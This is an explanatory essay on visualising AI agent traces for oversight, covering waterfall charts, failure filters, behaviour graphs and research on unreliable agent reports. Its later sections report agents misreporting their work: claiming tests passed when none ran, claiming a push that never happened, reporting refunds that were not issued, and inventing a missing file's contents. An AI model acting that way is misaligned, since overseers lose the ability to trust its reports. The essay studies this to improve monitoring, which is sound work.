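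Charts can be compared only if their data use the same definitions. Suppose a model call has 2,841 input tokens, of which the provider had stored 1,523 from an earlier call. The conventions and OpenAI's own figure both include all 2,841, but Anthropic's figure leaves out the stored tokens, as Holloran explains, so a program that copied it directly would record 1,318. Two identical calls would then look very different in any display of cost.

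### How a viewer draws the chart

The procedure is short:

1. Find the root, the span with no parent, and attach every other span to its parent.
2. Sort each span's children by start time.
3. Go through the tree from the top. Give each span a row, then give rows to everything beneath it before moving on to the next child of the same parent.
4. Place the bar. On a chart *W* pixels wide, its left edge is *W* × (span start − run start) ÷ run length, and its width is *W* × span duration ÷ run length.
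5. Indent the span's name by its depth in the tree, and colour the bar.

Only the name should be indented. If the bars moved too, they would no longer share a time axis.

Tools differ mostly in how they colour the bars. OpenSearch colours them by type, such as agent, model call or tool. Apache SkyWalking's *Meet Horizon UI · 6/16* describes a viewer that colours them by service and highlights those that ended in an error.

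Timing errors are easier to see in a waterfall than in text. One of the sample spans in OpenTelemetry's documentation ends four hours after it starts, although its parent lasts less than half a millisecond. This is presumably a typo in the hour (22 instead of 18), and it is easy to miss in text. In a waterfall drawn to scale, the child's bar would be about 30 million times as long as its parent's.

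A drawback of nesting is that the rows of a waterfall, unlike the entries in a raw log, are not always in time order. In a sample trace in OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, span C starts before span D, but D appears above C because it belongs to an earlier branch. When agents work in parallel, two steps that happened at the same moment can be dozens of rows apart.

A parent link also records only which span called which, not whose information a step used. If an orchestrator collects reports from three agents and writes an answer that relies on one of them, nothing in the tree connects the answer to that report. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans for steps that combine the results of several others. It recommends leaving the parent field empty for these steps because the field can hold only one parent. A viewer that builds its tree from parent links alone therefore has no proper place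 for them.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Greptime notes that if either side fails to pass the trace identifier along, the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces. The agent's waterfall then shows the tool call but not what happened inside the tool.

### A 60-second run

Suppose someone asks an agent system to update a payroll program with the 2026 tax thresholds. The orchestrator searches for them but gets the 2025 table. It passes the figures to a coding agent, which puts them into the program and runs the tests. The tests pass because they check only the program's arithmetic, which is correct. The orchestrator reports success, and the program now calculates everyone's tax from the 2025 thresholds.

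The run takes 60 seconds. On a chart 1,200 pixels wide, each second gets 20 pixels.

| Step | Called by | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Left edge (px) | Width (px) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (whole run) | – | 0 | 60 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Plan the work | Orchestrator | 0 | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| **Search for thresholds** | Orchestrator | 6 | 0.3 | 120 | **6** |
| Read results, instruct coder | Orchestrator | 6.3 | 7.7 | 126 | 154 |
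| Coder (whole turn) | Orchestrator | 14 | 38 | 280 | 760 |
| Write the code | Coder | 14 | 20 | 280 | 400 |
| **Run the tests** | Coder | 34 | 18 | 680 | **360** |
| Write the answer | Orchestrator | 52 | 8 | 1,040 | 160 |

The step where the agent's run went wrong is 6 pixels wide. The test run, which didn't cause the problem, took 60 times as long and is 360 pixels wide. The bar widths are proportional to duration, as Tufte's standard requires, but they draw the eye to the test run rather than to the faulty step.

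This follows from Munzner's channel ranking, because a waterfall uses two high-ranking channels, position on a common scale and length, to show time. Someone who wants to know why the run took a minute can immediately see its two longest steps, writing the code and running the tests. Colour or text has to show whether a step was correct. Colour usually shows type or status already, and all eight spans here have the same status because every operation finished without an error.

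The remaining way to catch this mistake is to read the text. A reader could notice "2025" in the search results, if the system recorded them. OpenSearch's tables of traces and spans show the beginning of each input and output in the row. This looks more useful for oversight than any colour scheme, because the reader can see the evidence before deciding where to click. It fails when the revealing detail comes after the cutoff, as it often will in a long page of search results.

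Some mistakes do show up in a waterfall. If the tests had finished in a tenth of a second instead of 18 seconds, a developer who knew the program might suspect that they had never really run. A waterfall also shows when an agent keeps repeating the same call or skips a step that similar runs include. To recognize such mistakes, though, a reader needs some idea of how long the steps normally take, which a single chart doesn't show.

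### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of steps that determined how long the run took. The search for it works backwards from the end of the run, starting with the child span that finished last. Each earlier span on the path is the child that had finished most recently when the next one started, back to the beginning of the run. The same method then applies inside each span on the path. Any time not covered by a child on the path belongs to the parent.

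Suppose one agent searches the web for 35 seconds while another reads files for 20 seconds, and a third then takes 10 seconds to combine their findings. The run takes 45 seconds, and its critical path is the web search followed by the combining step. Speeding up the file reader wouldn't shorten the run. Cutting 10 seconds from the web search would shorten it by 10 seconds, but cutting 20 would shorten it by only 15, because the combining step would then have to wait for the file reader.

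An engineer at Google wrote a program to extract these paths from Dapper's traces. The program helped show that brief network trouble along the critical path hardly affected how many searches the system could handle, but greatly affected the slowest searches. Sigelman and colleagues report that such findings settled many performance questions that engineers had been guessing at.

The critical path can mislead someone looking for the source of a mistake. The file reader in the example is not on the path, but if it copied the wrong figure, the final answer is wrong. In the payroll run, no two steps overlap, so every step is on the path and highlighting the path wouldn't distinguish any of them.

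The critical path is a similar idea to the decisive mistake that Zhang and colleagues define. A step is on the critical path if a faster version of it would have ended the run sooner, and it is a decisive mistake if a correct version would have made the run succeed. A viewer can work out the critical path from timestamps, but finding a decisive mistake requires knowing what the correct step would have been.

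### When the run is long

At 20 pixels a row, a screen 1,000 pixels high holds 50 spans, so a run with 2,000 spans fills 40 screens. If those spans follow one another across a width of 1,200 pixels, each bar is on average 0.6 pixels wide. Readers can easily compare the positions of two bars on a common scale when both are on the screen, but a reader on the thirtieth screen has to remember what was on the second.

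Some agent runs are smaller than this one. The baseball run had 71 messages, and even at two spans per message it would fill fewer than three screens. Large traces come from agents that work for hours, and from viewers that also show the underlying databases and servers. Google often saw traces with thousands of spans in 2010, long before traces included language models. OpenSearch's sample query for fetching a whole trace stops at 1,000 spans, which would be half of the trace discussed here.

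Current tools offer several remedies. Vendors' pages are good evidence of what a tool displays, but not of whether it helps people catch more errors, so for now the best way to judge each remedy is by how it works.

**Collapsing** a branch replaces everything in it with one row. If the 2,000 spans belong to 20 main branches, the run fits on one screen. This works well for someone who knows which branch to open. An overseer has only the closed row's name, duration and status to go on, and the status can be falsely reassuring. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* states that a program should not mark an operation as failed if it handled the error, so a closed branch can look healthy with a failed step inside. This is usually harmless, but sometimes the agent has handled a missing file by making up its contents.

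**Agent lanes.** Each agent gets one horizontal lane that holds everything it does. Honeycomb's *Agent Timeline* (2026) uses lanes to show parallel work and handoffs between agents. Lanes work well because region of space is the best channel for categories in the channel ranking, and "which agent" is a category. They also leave colour free for something else. Two agents that duplicate each other's work, or pass a task back and forth, should be much easier to spot than in a waterfall.

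Five agents need only five lanes, however long the run is, but the spans can still be crowded within each lane. If all five agents are busy throughout and share 2,000 spans equally, each lane holds 400 spans at 3 pixels each. Lanes also lose most of the nesting, so a reader has to go back to the waterfall to see what called what, and Honeycomb links to one. Lanes would make little difference in the payroll run, because the bad search would still be a 6-pixel mark, in the orchestrator's lane instead of the third row.

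**Equal-sized message blocks.** A designer can drop the time scale and show the steps in order as blocks of equal size. The payroll run has six steps, excluding the two containers (the whole run and the coder's whole turn), so each step gets 200 pixels. The search grows from 6 pixels to 200, and the test run shrinks from 360 to 200. Cloudflare's tool does something similar in its session replay, which shows the conversation message by message next to a separate waterfall for timing.

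Of the remedies that change the drawing, this one does the most for oversight, because a step's duration no longer determines how much attention it gets. It also leaves room to show part of the message. But it can't show which block is wrong, and it doesn't shorten the trace. A run with 2,000 messages still has 2,000 blocks, and the reader has lost the timing clues that might have helped them skip some.

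### Showing only the failures

Filtering is the most tempting remedy because it can reduce 40 screens to a few rows. Honeycomb shows a red count of failures at the top of the screen and has a "Show Failures Only" switch. In Honeycomb's example, an agent stopped in the middle of a refund, and turning on the switch shows that a tool had called a rate-limited payments service six times before the agent stopped. The filter works very well for this kind of fault.

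As with the misread table in the baseball run, wrong content does not count as a failure. The search in the payroll run returned results for the wrong year but raised no error, so under OpenTelemetry's rules its status must stay unset. The software that fills in the status field cannot detect that the year is wrong.

With the filter on, the payroll run therefore shows no failed steps, and the failure count is zero. Sentry's *AI agent observability* describes a similar case, in which a request returns a success code in 4.2 seconds even though the third of its five model calls picked the wrong tool. The tool returns outdated information, and the model summarizes it faithfully.

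The filter can also pick out the wrong thing. If the coder's first test run had crashed, and the coder had then fixed the bug and rerun the tests, the filter would show the crash, which no longer matters, and still hide the search. Whether an error code signals a problem depends on the context, as OpenTelemetry acknowledges. "Not found", for example, isn't a problem when a program is only checking whether a page exists.

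The "Show Failures Only" filter catches most crashes but almost no plausible steps with the wrong content, and it raises some false alarms. It is useful to a developer debugging a known crash. It is risky for an overseer, mostly because of its name. An overseer who turns it on and sees an empty screen could easily conclude that nothing went wrong in the run. "Show steps that returned an error" would be a clumsier but more accurate name.

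A better filter would need to judge content. OpenTelemetry's conventions include an evaluation record for this, which stores a score and a label such as "relevant". Honeycomb can attach such scores to spans, along with users' feedback and reviewers' labels. The evaluator will often be another language model. If it flags 90% of wrong steps and 2% of sound ones, then in a run of 2,000 steps with one mistake, it would flag about 40 sound steps and probably the wrong one too. The flagged steps would fit on one screen instead of 40. But one time in ten the evaluator would miss the mistake, and a reader who checked the flagged steps and found them all sound could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the run was fine.

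## Architecture maps and behaviour graphs

An architecture map draws each agent, tool and data store in a system as a node and the calls between them as links. It stays the same size however long the run is, whereas a trace waterfall gets longer with every step. A run of 2,000 spans by Magentic-One's five agents fills 40 screens as a waterfall, but the map needs only five nodes. The map saves this space by discarding the order of the steps. Behaviour graphs, a newer kind of diagram, use steps or kinds of step as nodes and keep at least some of the order.

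### What may call what, and what did

A declared map uses the code to show which components may call which, while an observed map uses the spans of one or more runs to show which calls actually happened. Magentic-One's declared map links the orchestrator to the other four agents. For a question that needs only the web, the observed map might have a single link, from the orchestrator to the web surfer.

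Comparing the two maps is often more useful than reading either alone. Nobody planned for a call that appears only on the observed map. A link that appears only on the declared map may lead to a tool that the task didn't need, or to a check that the agent skipped. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, one display of software calls helped people spot unwanted calls that were in a program but not in its specification. With agents, the comparison can miss what agent-written code does. If an agent writes and runs a program that sends an email, the observed map shows only that the agent ran some code, unless something records the program's own calls.

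Deriving the observed map takes four steps:

1. Assign each span to a component, using the agent or tool name recorded in it. An agent's model calls count as part of the agent.
2. Draw one node for each component.
3. Look up each span's parent. If the parent belongs to a different component, add one to the count on the link between them.
4. Put the number of errors and the average or longest delay on the same link.

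The eight spans of the payroll run from the previous section merge into four nodes (the orchestrator, the search tool, the coder and the test runner) and three links, each with one call and no errors. The delays are 0.3 seconds for the search, 38 for the coder and 18 for the tests. Adding them would count the testing time twice, because the coder's 38 seconds include the 18 seconds of testing. If link width shows delay, the search has the thinnest link on the map, even though it returned the wrong year's tax thresholds.

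Averages can hide a problem too. If 99 calls take one second each and another takes 101 seconds, the link shows an average of two seconds. The longest delay is better to show when rare events matter.

The agent graph in OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* has boxes and arrows like an architecture map, but each box is one span, so ten searches produce ten boxes. It shows the same tree as the waterfall, with a small bar in each box for the duration. Because it keeps every step, it grows with the run.

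### The edit and the test

Suppose a coding agent does the same job twice. In run A it edits a file and then tests it. In run B it tests the file and then edits it. Only run B ends with untested code, yet the two maps are identical:

| Link | Calls in run A | Calls in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent → editor | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent → test runner | 1 | 1 |

Colours and line widths cannot show the difference, because the merging has already removed it. Numbering the calls would work here, but not for an agent that makes 40 edits and runs the tests 40 times, since each link would need 40 numbers. If the agent edits and tests through the same command line, the map may not have separate nodes for editing and testing.

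A map can show that an agent never ran a test. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a coding agent found a bug in the Django web framework, edited the file once and submitted the result without running anything. A map with a separate node for the test runner would show no link to that node. The fix was still correct, so even a clear warning sign will sometimes be a false alarm.

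### Graphectory: order and phases

Behaviour graphs avoid the problem by keeping the steps, but they need links between those steps. A trace's parent links show only which span called which. Each of the three systems described here gets its links in a different way and is prone to different errors.

In Graphectory, a system by Liu and colleagues, most links follow the order of the log. Each distinct action is a node, and an arrow leads from each action to the one that came next. If the agent repeats a command with the same arguments, the arrow returns to the existing node, so repetition appears as a loop. A second set of links follows the file hierarchy, from folder to file to block of code. When the two sets point in opposite directions, the agent has been moving back and forth through the project.

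Graphectory also assigns actions to phases: localization (finding the bug), patching (changing the program) and validation (checking the change). Some commands can belong to more than one phase, so Graphectory uses a rule based on the agent's earlier actions. For example, running a test counts as localization before the agent has changed the program and as validation afterwards.

The system then shortens the run to a string of letters. The Django run without a test becomes L₆P, for six localization actions and one patch. Another agent's repair of the same bug becomes L₅P₅LPV, because that agent looked for the bug again after five edits, made one more edit and then ran a test. The same rule separates the two runs that the architecture map could not, since run A becomes PV and run B becomes LP.

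Log order is easy to recover, so these links are seldom wrong, but the phase labels can be. The rule doesn't check whether a test is related to the edit, so an agent that changes the tax code and then tests the login page gets a V. A string can also contain every phase and still end with an untested edit, as LPVP does. The payroll run would be labelled LPV if the web search counts as localization. Its thresholds are wrong even though a careful programmer would follow the same sequence.

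Liu and colleagues applied the method to 4,000 runs by two coding agents, each using four language models that are now well out of date. Runs that failed to fix the bug had larger graphs with more repetition. A large, repetitive graph is therefore a reasonable cue for deciding which run to open, but a small graph with little repetition doesn't establish that the run succeeded.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turned the method into an interactive display. The logs average 35,664 lines, while the graphs average only about 35 nodes and 50 links. Most of this reduction comes from moving the text behind the nodes, where someone still has to click to read it. Merging repeated actions reduces the graphs by only about 15%.

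In a small test, five people answered five questions about sets of 25 runs, first with a command-line viewer and then with the graph viewer. They got 2 of 25 answers right with the command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the graph viewer. But the questions suited the graph viewer. For instance, people had to find a run in which a command occurred at least 20 times, or one with a thought longer than 700 characters, and the viewer shows the length of a thought by the size of an arrowhead. They had also practised the task by the time they used the graph viewer. The result is good evidence that the graph makes loops and long messages easy to find, but none of the questions was about whether the agent had made a mistake.

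### AgentTrails: whose output a step used

In the payroll run, the coder relied on figures from the search, but no parent link connects them. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, try to recover such connections. Their graph has two kinds of node, tool calls and the things that calls produce or use, such as files and values. It builds the links in three stages:

1. If a file name, web address or other identifier from an earlier result reappears in the input to a later call, the program links them.
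2. Weaker matches, such as a shared value, search term or column name, become candidates.
3. A language model reviews the draft and proposes changes. The program rejects any that would break the format or make a step depend on something that hadn't happened yet.

The graph keeps the three sources of links distinguishable, which matters because they are not equally reliable. An exact match on a file name is strong evidence of a link, though an agent may open a file and ignore it. A match on a value can be a coincidence, since the number 12 may be a month in one step and a price in another. The program can also miss real links. If an agent reads a table, rounds a figure and uses the rounded number, the program may find no matching text. The language model could restore that link, but it could also invent a plausible link that doesn't exist.

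For the payroll run, a good reconstruction would link the search results to the coder's edit through the threshold figures. A developer who knew the thresholds were wrong could follow that link directly back to the search, which neither the waterfall nor the architecture map allows. An overseer who didn't suspect an error would see nothing unusual in the link or the steps it connects.

It isn't yet clear how often the reconstruction is right. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces and call the early results promising, but they haven't finished the evaluation. Their demonstrations are still useful as examples. In one physics calculation, several constants fed into an intermediate value, which two later steps used. If that value had been wrong, the graph would have shown at a glance how far the error could spread.

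AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs. It compares calls by their tool, inputs, outputs and position in the graph, then groups those that are similar enough. Larger nodes and thicker links mean that more runs had that step or connection. Wu and colleagues have not yet decided how much weight to give each feature, and a bad grouping would hide a real difference between runs or show one that doesn't exist.

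Merging can also create paths that no run took. Suppose one run searches the official tax site, extracts a table and updates the program, while another searches a forum, extracts a table and writes a note. If the two extraction steps merge, the graph contains a path from the forum to the program. AgentTrails uses colour to show which runs each part came from, so a careful reader can rule the path out, but readers are less likely to check as the graph gets denser.

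### TraceView: links that people label

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits each step of a coding agent's run into a thought, an action and a result. Fixed templates then propose links, such as from a result to the next thought. A person judges each link and gives it one of 12 labels, including "follow-up", "repetition", "no influence" and "misinterpretation". For example, if a test fails and the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it in its next thought, the person labels the link between the two "misinterpretation".

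Of the three systems, only TraceView can directly show that an agent misunderstood something, and a person has to notice the misunderstanding first. The graph therefore helps people record and share a diagnosis more than it helps them make one. It also connects only parts of the same step or of neighbouring steps, so it can't link a misread page at step 3 to the wrong answer at step 30.

Labelling is slow. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project by Bouzenia and Pradel that labelled 14,000 pairs in 120 runs, and the first round alone took months. Five researchers who tried TraceView mostly rated it easier to scan and more efficient than raw logs. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5 out of 5. The survey didn't measure whether they found more errors.

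### Links or a matrix

All these graphs become harder to read when links cross. A matrix avoids this by showing the network as a table, with a row for each caller, a column for each component it might call, and a filled cell wherever a call took place. But following a path in a matrix means jumping between rows and columns. To get from A to C through B, a reader has to find B's column in A's row, then go to B's row and find C's column.

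*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) is the best-known comparison. It tested seven tasks, such as finding the node with the most links, on random networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Matrices did better on most tasks when networks had more than 20 nodes. Node-link diagrams were always better for finding paths.

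An agent system with more than 20 components doesn't necessarily need a matrix, because the random networks were unusually dense. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020) reports that they had up to 3,600 links among 100 nodes, or 36 per node. Few agent systems are that dense. If an orchestrator calls every other component and there are no other calls, the system has slightly less than one link per node.

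Node-link diagrams did better in later experiments on sparser networks. Ren, Marusich and colleagues, in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, gave 600 people a social network with either 20 people and 19 links or 50 people and 71 links. Those with node-link diagrams were more accurate and took about a fifth less time, although their advantage was smaller on the larger network. People with matrices also got faster with practice and steadily narrowed the difference in time, so a short test may underestimate how useful matrices would be to a developer who used one every day.

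In *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov tested 864 people on networks of 258 and 332 nodes, with four to six links per node. Node-link diagrams were generally better for following connections and remembering what was shown, while matrices were better for finding neighbours shared by two nodes and for some questions about groups.

Matrices have a clearer advantage when the overall pattern or the direction of the links matters. In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) showed 150 people directed networks. When asked which of four types a 500-node network belonged to, people were right 92% of the time with a matrix and 54% with a node-link diagram. When asked whether a node in a 50-node network had more incoming or outgoing links, they were right 80% of the time with a matrix and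 72% with a node-link diagram.

The effect of size alone is less settled. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025) reports that people got better at finding paths with both kinds of display as the number of nodes increased, whereas Ghoniem and colleagues found the opposite for node-link diagrams. Density and task are therefore safer criteria for choosing a display than a fixed number of nodes.

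The average graph in Graphectory Viewer has about 1.4 links per node, almost the same as Ren and colleagues' larger network, so a node-link diagram suits it. A matrix would suit a system in which 50 agents can all call one another, since that allows 2,450 different links. It would also work well for comparing declared and observed calls, because every possible call has its own cell and an undeclared call fills one that should be empty.

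Some systems fall in between, with teams of agents that message each other constantly but rarely message other teams. *NodeTrix* (2007) proposed a hybrid for networks like these that draws each dense group as a small matrix and connects the groups with links. *A User Study on Hybrid Graph Visualizations* (Di Giacomo, Didimo and colleagues, 2021) found that hybrids can make people more accurate on some tasks, but slower.

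Participants in these experiments answered specific questions, often about particular nodes. The results apply well to a developer who wants to know what a tool depends on, but they provide little evidence about whether an overseer would notice a suspicious link without being told to look for one.

### Comparing runs

An agent system can take a different route each time it does the same task, so a map of one run may not be typical. A single map that adds up the calls from all the runs hides their order. Suppose a coding agent does its job 20 times, editing and then testing in 18 runs, and testing and then editing in the other two. The combined map shows 20 calls to the editor and 20 to the test runner, the same as if the agent had edited first every time.

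Small multiples, Tufte's rows of small charts with a shared design, keep the runs separate. Each of the 20 runs could be drawn as a short strip of coloured phases. Eighteen strips would show patching and then validation, and two would show localization and then patching. Sorting the strips by pattern would put those two side by side. Small architecture maps wouldn't show this difference, because all 20 would be identical.

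Small multiples of maps are more useful when runs differ in which components they call. Each component then has to be in the same place in every map. Many layout programs position nodes according to their links, so one extra call can rearrange the whole map and make two similar runs look unrelated. Calculating one layout from all the runs together prevents this, although the layout is slightly worse for each run.

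Filipov, Arleo and colleagues (2022), in *On Time and Space*, used such a shared layout in an experiment with 68 students. The students answered questions about how networks of 35 to 45 nodes changed over four moments. With node-link diagrams, the results were:

| How the four versions appeared | Time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 100 s | 65% |
| Overlaid in different colours | 105 s | 63% |
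| Automatic animation | 109 s | 71% |
| Animation with a slider | 111 s | 52% |

Students worked fastest and felt most confident with the side-by-side diagrams, but they were more accurate with the automatic animation. They liked the slider best, although they were least accurate with it.

Animation is still a poor choice for comparing separate runs. It suits a network that changes over time, but 20 attempts at a task have no natural order, and a reader would have to remember the third attempt while watching the seventeenth. Showing the runs side by side is the better default, although students complained that this split their attention even with four diagrams.

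For large collections, Graphectory Viewer combines the phase strings into a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band shows how many runs moved from one phase to the next. A slider removes the narrow bands. AgentTrails lets people fade or remove steps that few runs share. Both controls make the usual behaviour easier to see, but they can also hide rare behaviour that an overseer needs to see. For example, a threshold of three runs would hide the two runs that ended with untested code. A display for oversight should let people hide the common paths as well as the rare ones.

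### Structure, order, cause and recurrence

The displays answer different questions, and a good answer to one can look like an answer to another:

| Display | Structure: what called what? | Order: what came first? | Cause: whose output did a step use? | Recurrence: how many runs did this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture map | Yes | No | No | Only total calls, unless each run has its own map |
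| Graphectory | No, it shows actions rather than components | Yes | No | Yes, through phase summaries |
| AgentTrails | Partly, for tools | Only where one step used another's output | Yes, if it recovered the link correctly | Yes, through merged graphs |
| TraceView | No | Yes | Only between nearby steps, as judged by a person | No |

"Cause" needs the most caution. A link from a search to an edit means the edit probably used the search results. It doesn't mean the search caused an error in the edit, because the agent may have miscopied correct results.

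Dependency links, even imperfect ones, are most useful to a developer tracing a known error, because the developer can check each link against the text. An overseer would do better to start with the order of the agent's actions and how often they recur, which can reveal a skipped test or an unusual route before anyone suspects a fault. The architecture map is most useful for spotting unplanned calls and explaining the system to newcomers. It is probably the easiest of these displays to understand, but that is a weak reason to rely on it for catching errors, and a flowchart of an agent's work did poorly in one user test.

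## When the trace or its summary is wrong

Many agent displays draw on text the agent wrote about its own work, or on another model's summary of that text, whereas a sales chart draws on till and invoice records. The text or summary may be wrong, so a waterfall chart or graph can reproduce it exactly and still mislead the reader.

### Four layers of a record

The payroll run, in which an agent used the 2025 tax thresholds for 2026, shows what an agent display may contain:

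| Layer | Example from the payroll run | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events | A search returned a page, a file changed, the tests ended without an error | The record may be incomplete, and a call may run without having the intended effect |
| Stated plans and reasons | "I will use the 2026 thresholds" | The agent may do something else |
| Generated summary | "Updated the thresholds for 2026; all tests pass" | It may omit or misdescribe steps |
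| Generated verdict | "Completed" | It may rest on the summary and not on the result |

Software records the events as they happen, and a language model writes everything else. In this run the recorded events are accurate, but the plan, the summary and the verdict all repeat the same mistake about the year. Because these three are not independent, their agreement adds no evidence that the year is correct.

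In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. The participant believed the log, although the interface also had a live view of the browser and stored screenshots. This was the only failure in nine attempts at the task, which is too few to show how common such mistakes are. Displaying the log more clearly wouldn't have helped, because the participant had read it correctly.

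### Plans and reports against actions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines how often coding agents' accounts depart from what they did. It covers 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used agents on their own projects. For each session, it compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message to the developer, using whichever of the three existed.

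A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agent's text. The researchers then sorted plans, actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so that they could compare the sequences:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ number of steps in the report

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with or without gaps. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It instead reads the file and edits it twice, then reports an edit and a test run. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5, and the positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

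On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Much of the omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action.

Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, 39% of the reports resembled the plan more than the log, and this was more common when the agent had strayed further from its plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of that correlation is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report cannot resemble the plan more than the log. The 39% is therefore firmer evidence than the correlation, but it is based on types of action and doesn't measure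 whether the reports were true.

Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the only commands it had run were text searches of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push. The study gives no reliable rate for such claims. A language model judged 35% of all claims unsupported, but it was too lenient. On 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%.

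Two of the results suggest that a useful warning would be hard to design. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and divergence from the plan did not predict such changes. A display that highlighted every abandoned step would mostly draw attention to harmless changes of plan. These were all coding sessions, and 83% came from one tool, so agents that do other work may behave differently.

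### Atlas: from the summary to the products

One remedy is to link the account to what the agent produced. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a workspace for people who leave a research agent running for an hour or more. Runs in their main study averaged 170 artefacts each, such as papers the agent found, hypotheses, experiments and findings.

Atlas shows the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn by the agent, and branches show which directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card showing what the agent did, why, and which artefacts resulted. The artefacts also appear in a list, a timeline, topic clusters, a table, a two-axis plot and a relationship graph. A researcher who doubts a finding can follow it back to the turn that produced it, then open the experiment and read its code and results.

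The artefacts give the reader something to check, but the tree is still partly the agent's own account. Its instructions tell it to write a "Decision" block, and in some phases to list two or three deferred options there. The runs averaged 16 turns and 22 deferred options. Some of those branches may be alternatives that the agent seriously considered, and others may exist because the instructions asked for them. The agent also has to name the items it focused on, and the tree uses those names to link an analysis to its sources. If the agent names the wrong source, the link will be wrong too. (DiLLS, a tool for developers, depends on generated text in a similar way, because it builds its overview by questioning the model.)

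Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace that had a chat, a file viewer and the same kinds of information. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. All of them felt more confident about what to do next with Atlas. Suh and colleagues did not test whether the researchers understood the runs correctly, so it is unclear whether their added confidence was justified.

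In a later trial, six of the participants used Atlas for about a week. One of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. I would give such cases more weight than the ratings if there were more of them, but one case shows only that the tree can expose a misleading summary.

### When "completed" is a claim

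Agents often report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecoms tasks differed in other ways too, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

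Asking another model for a verdict didn't reliably identify false successes. Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on the words in the conversations reached 0.83, but it must be trained on labelled examples from similar work. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

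A judge can also look beyond the conversation. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated manager that splits the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the agent's files, and either marks the session "solved" or sends the agent back to work. Checking the files is better than trusting the closing message. In one experiment, a single audit raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. But the manager audited only runs that a program had already found incomplete, and the program checked only whether the files existed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a "solved" verdict is wrong.

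### Marking the faulty step

Other tools try to mark the step where a run went wrong. Two benchmarks from 2025 established ways to test this. Who&When contains 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues collected, each with one decisive step. *TRAIL* requires tools to find every error in a trace. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), *TRAIL*'s strictest score counts a marked error only if both its location and category are right.

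Early results were poor. Zhao and colleagues note that models found only a small fraction of the errors in *TRAIL*. On Who&When, the original methods found the exact step in 25.5% of the shorter traces and 8.8% of the longer ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step, without reading the trace, is correct for about 12% of the longer ones.

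Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the trace into a graph showing which earlier steps each step relied on, then uses a model to search that graph and check it against the log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and keeps only the steps connected to it. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps by their wording.

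| Failures | Average steps | Exact step found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter traces | 9 | 55% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Who&When, longer traces | 52 | 29% | Bakish and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 156 | 24% | Luo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | 27 | 27% | Duan and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | 6 | 91% | Duan and colleagues |

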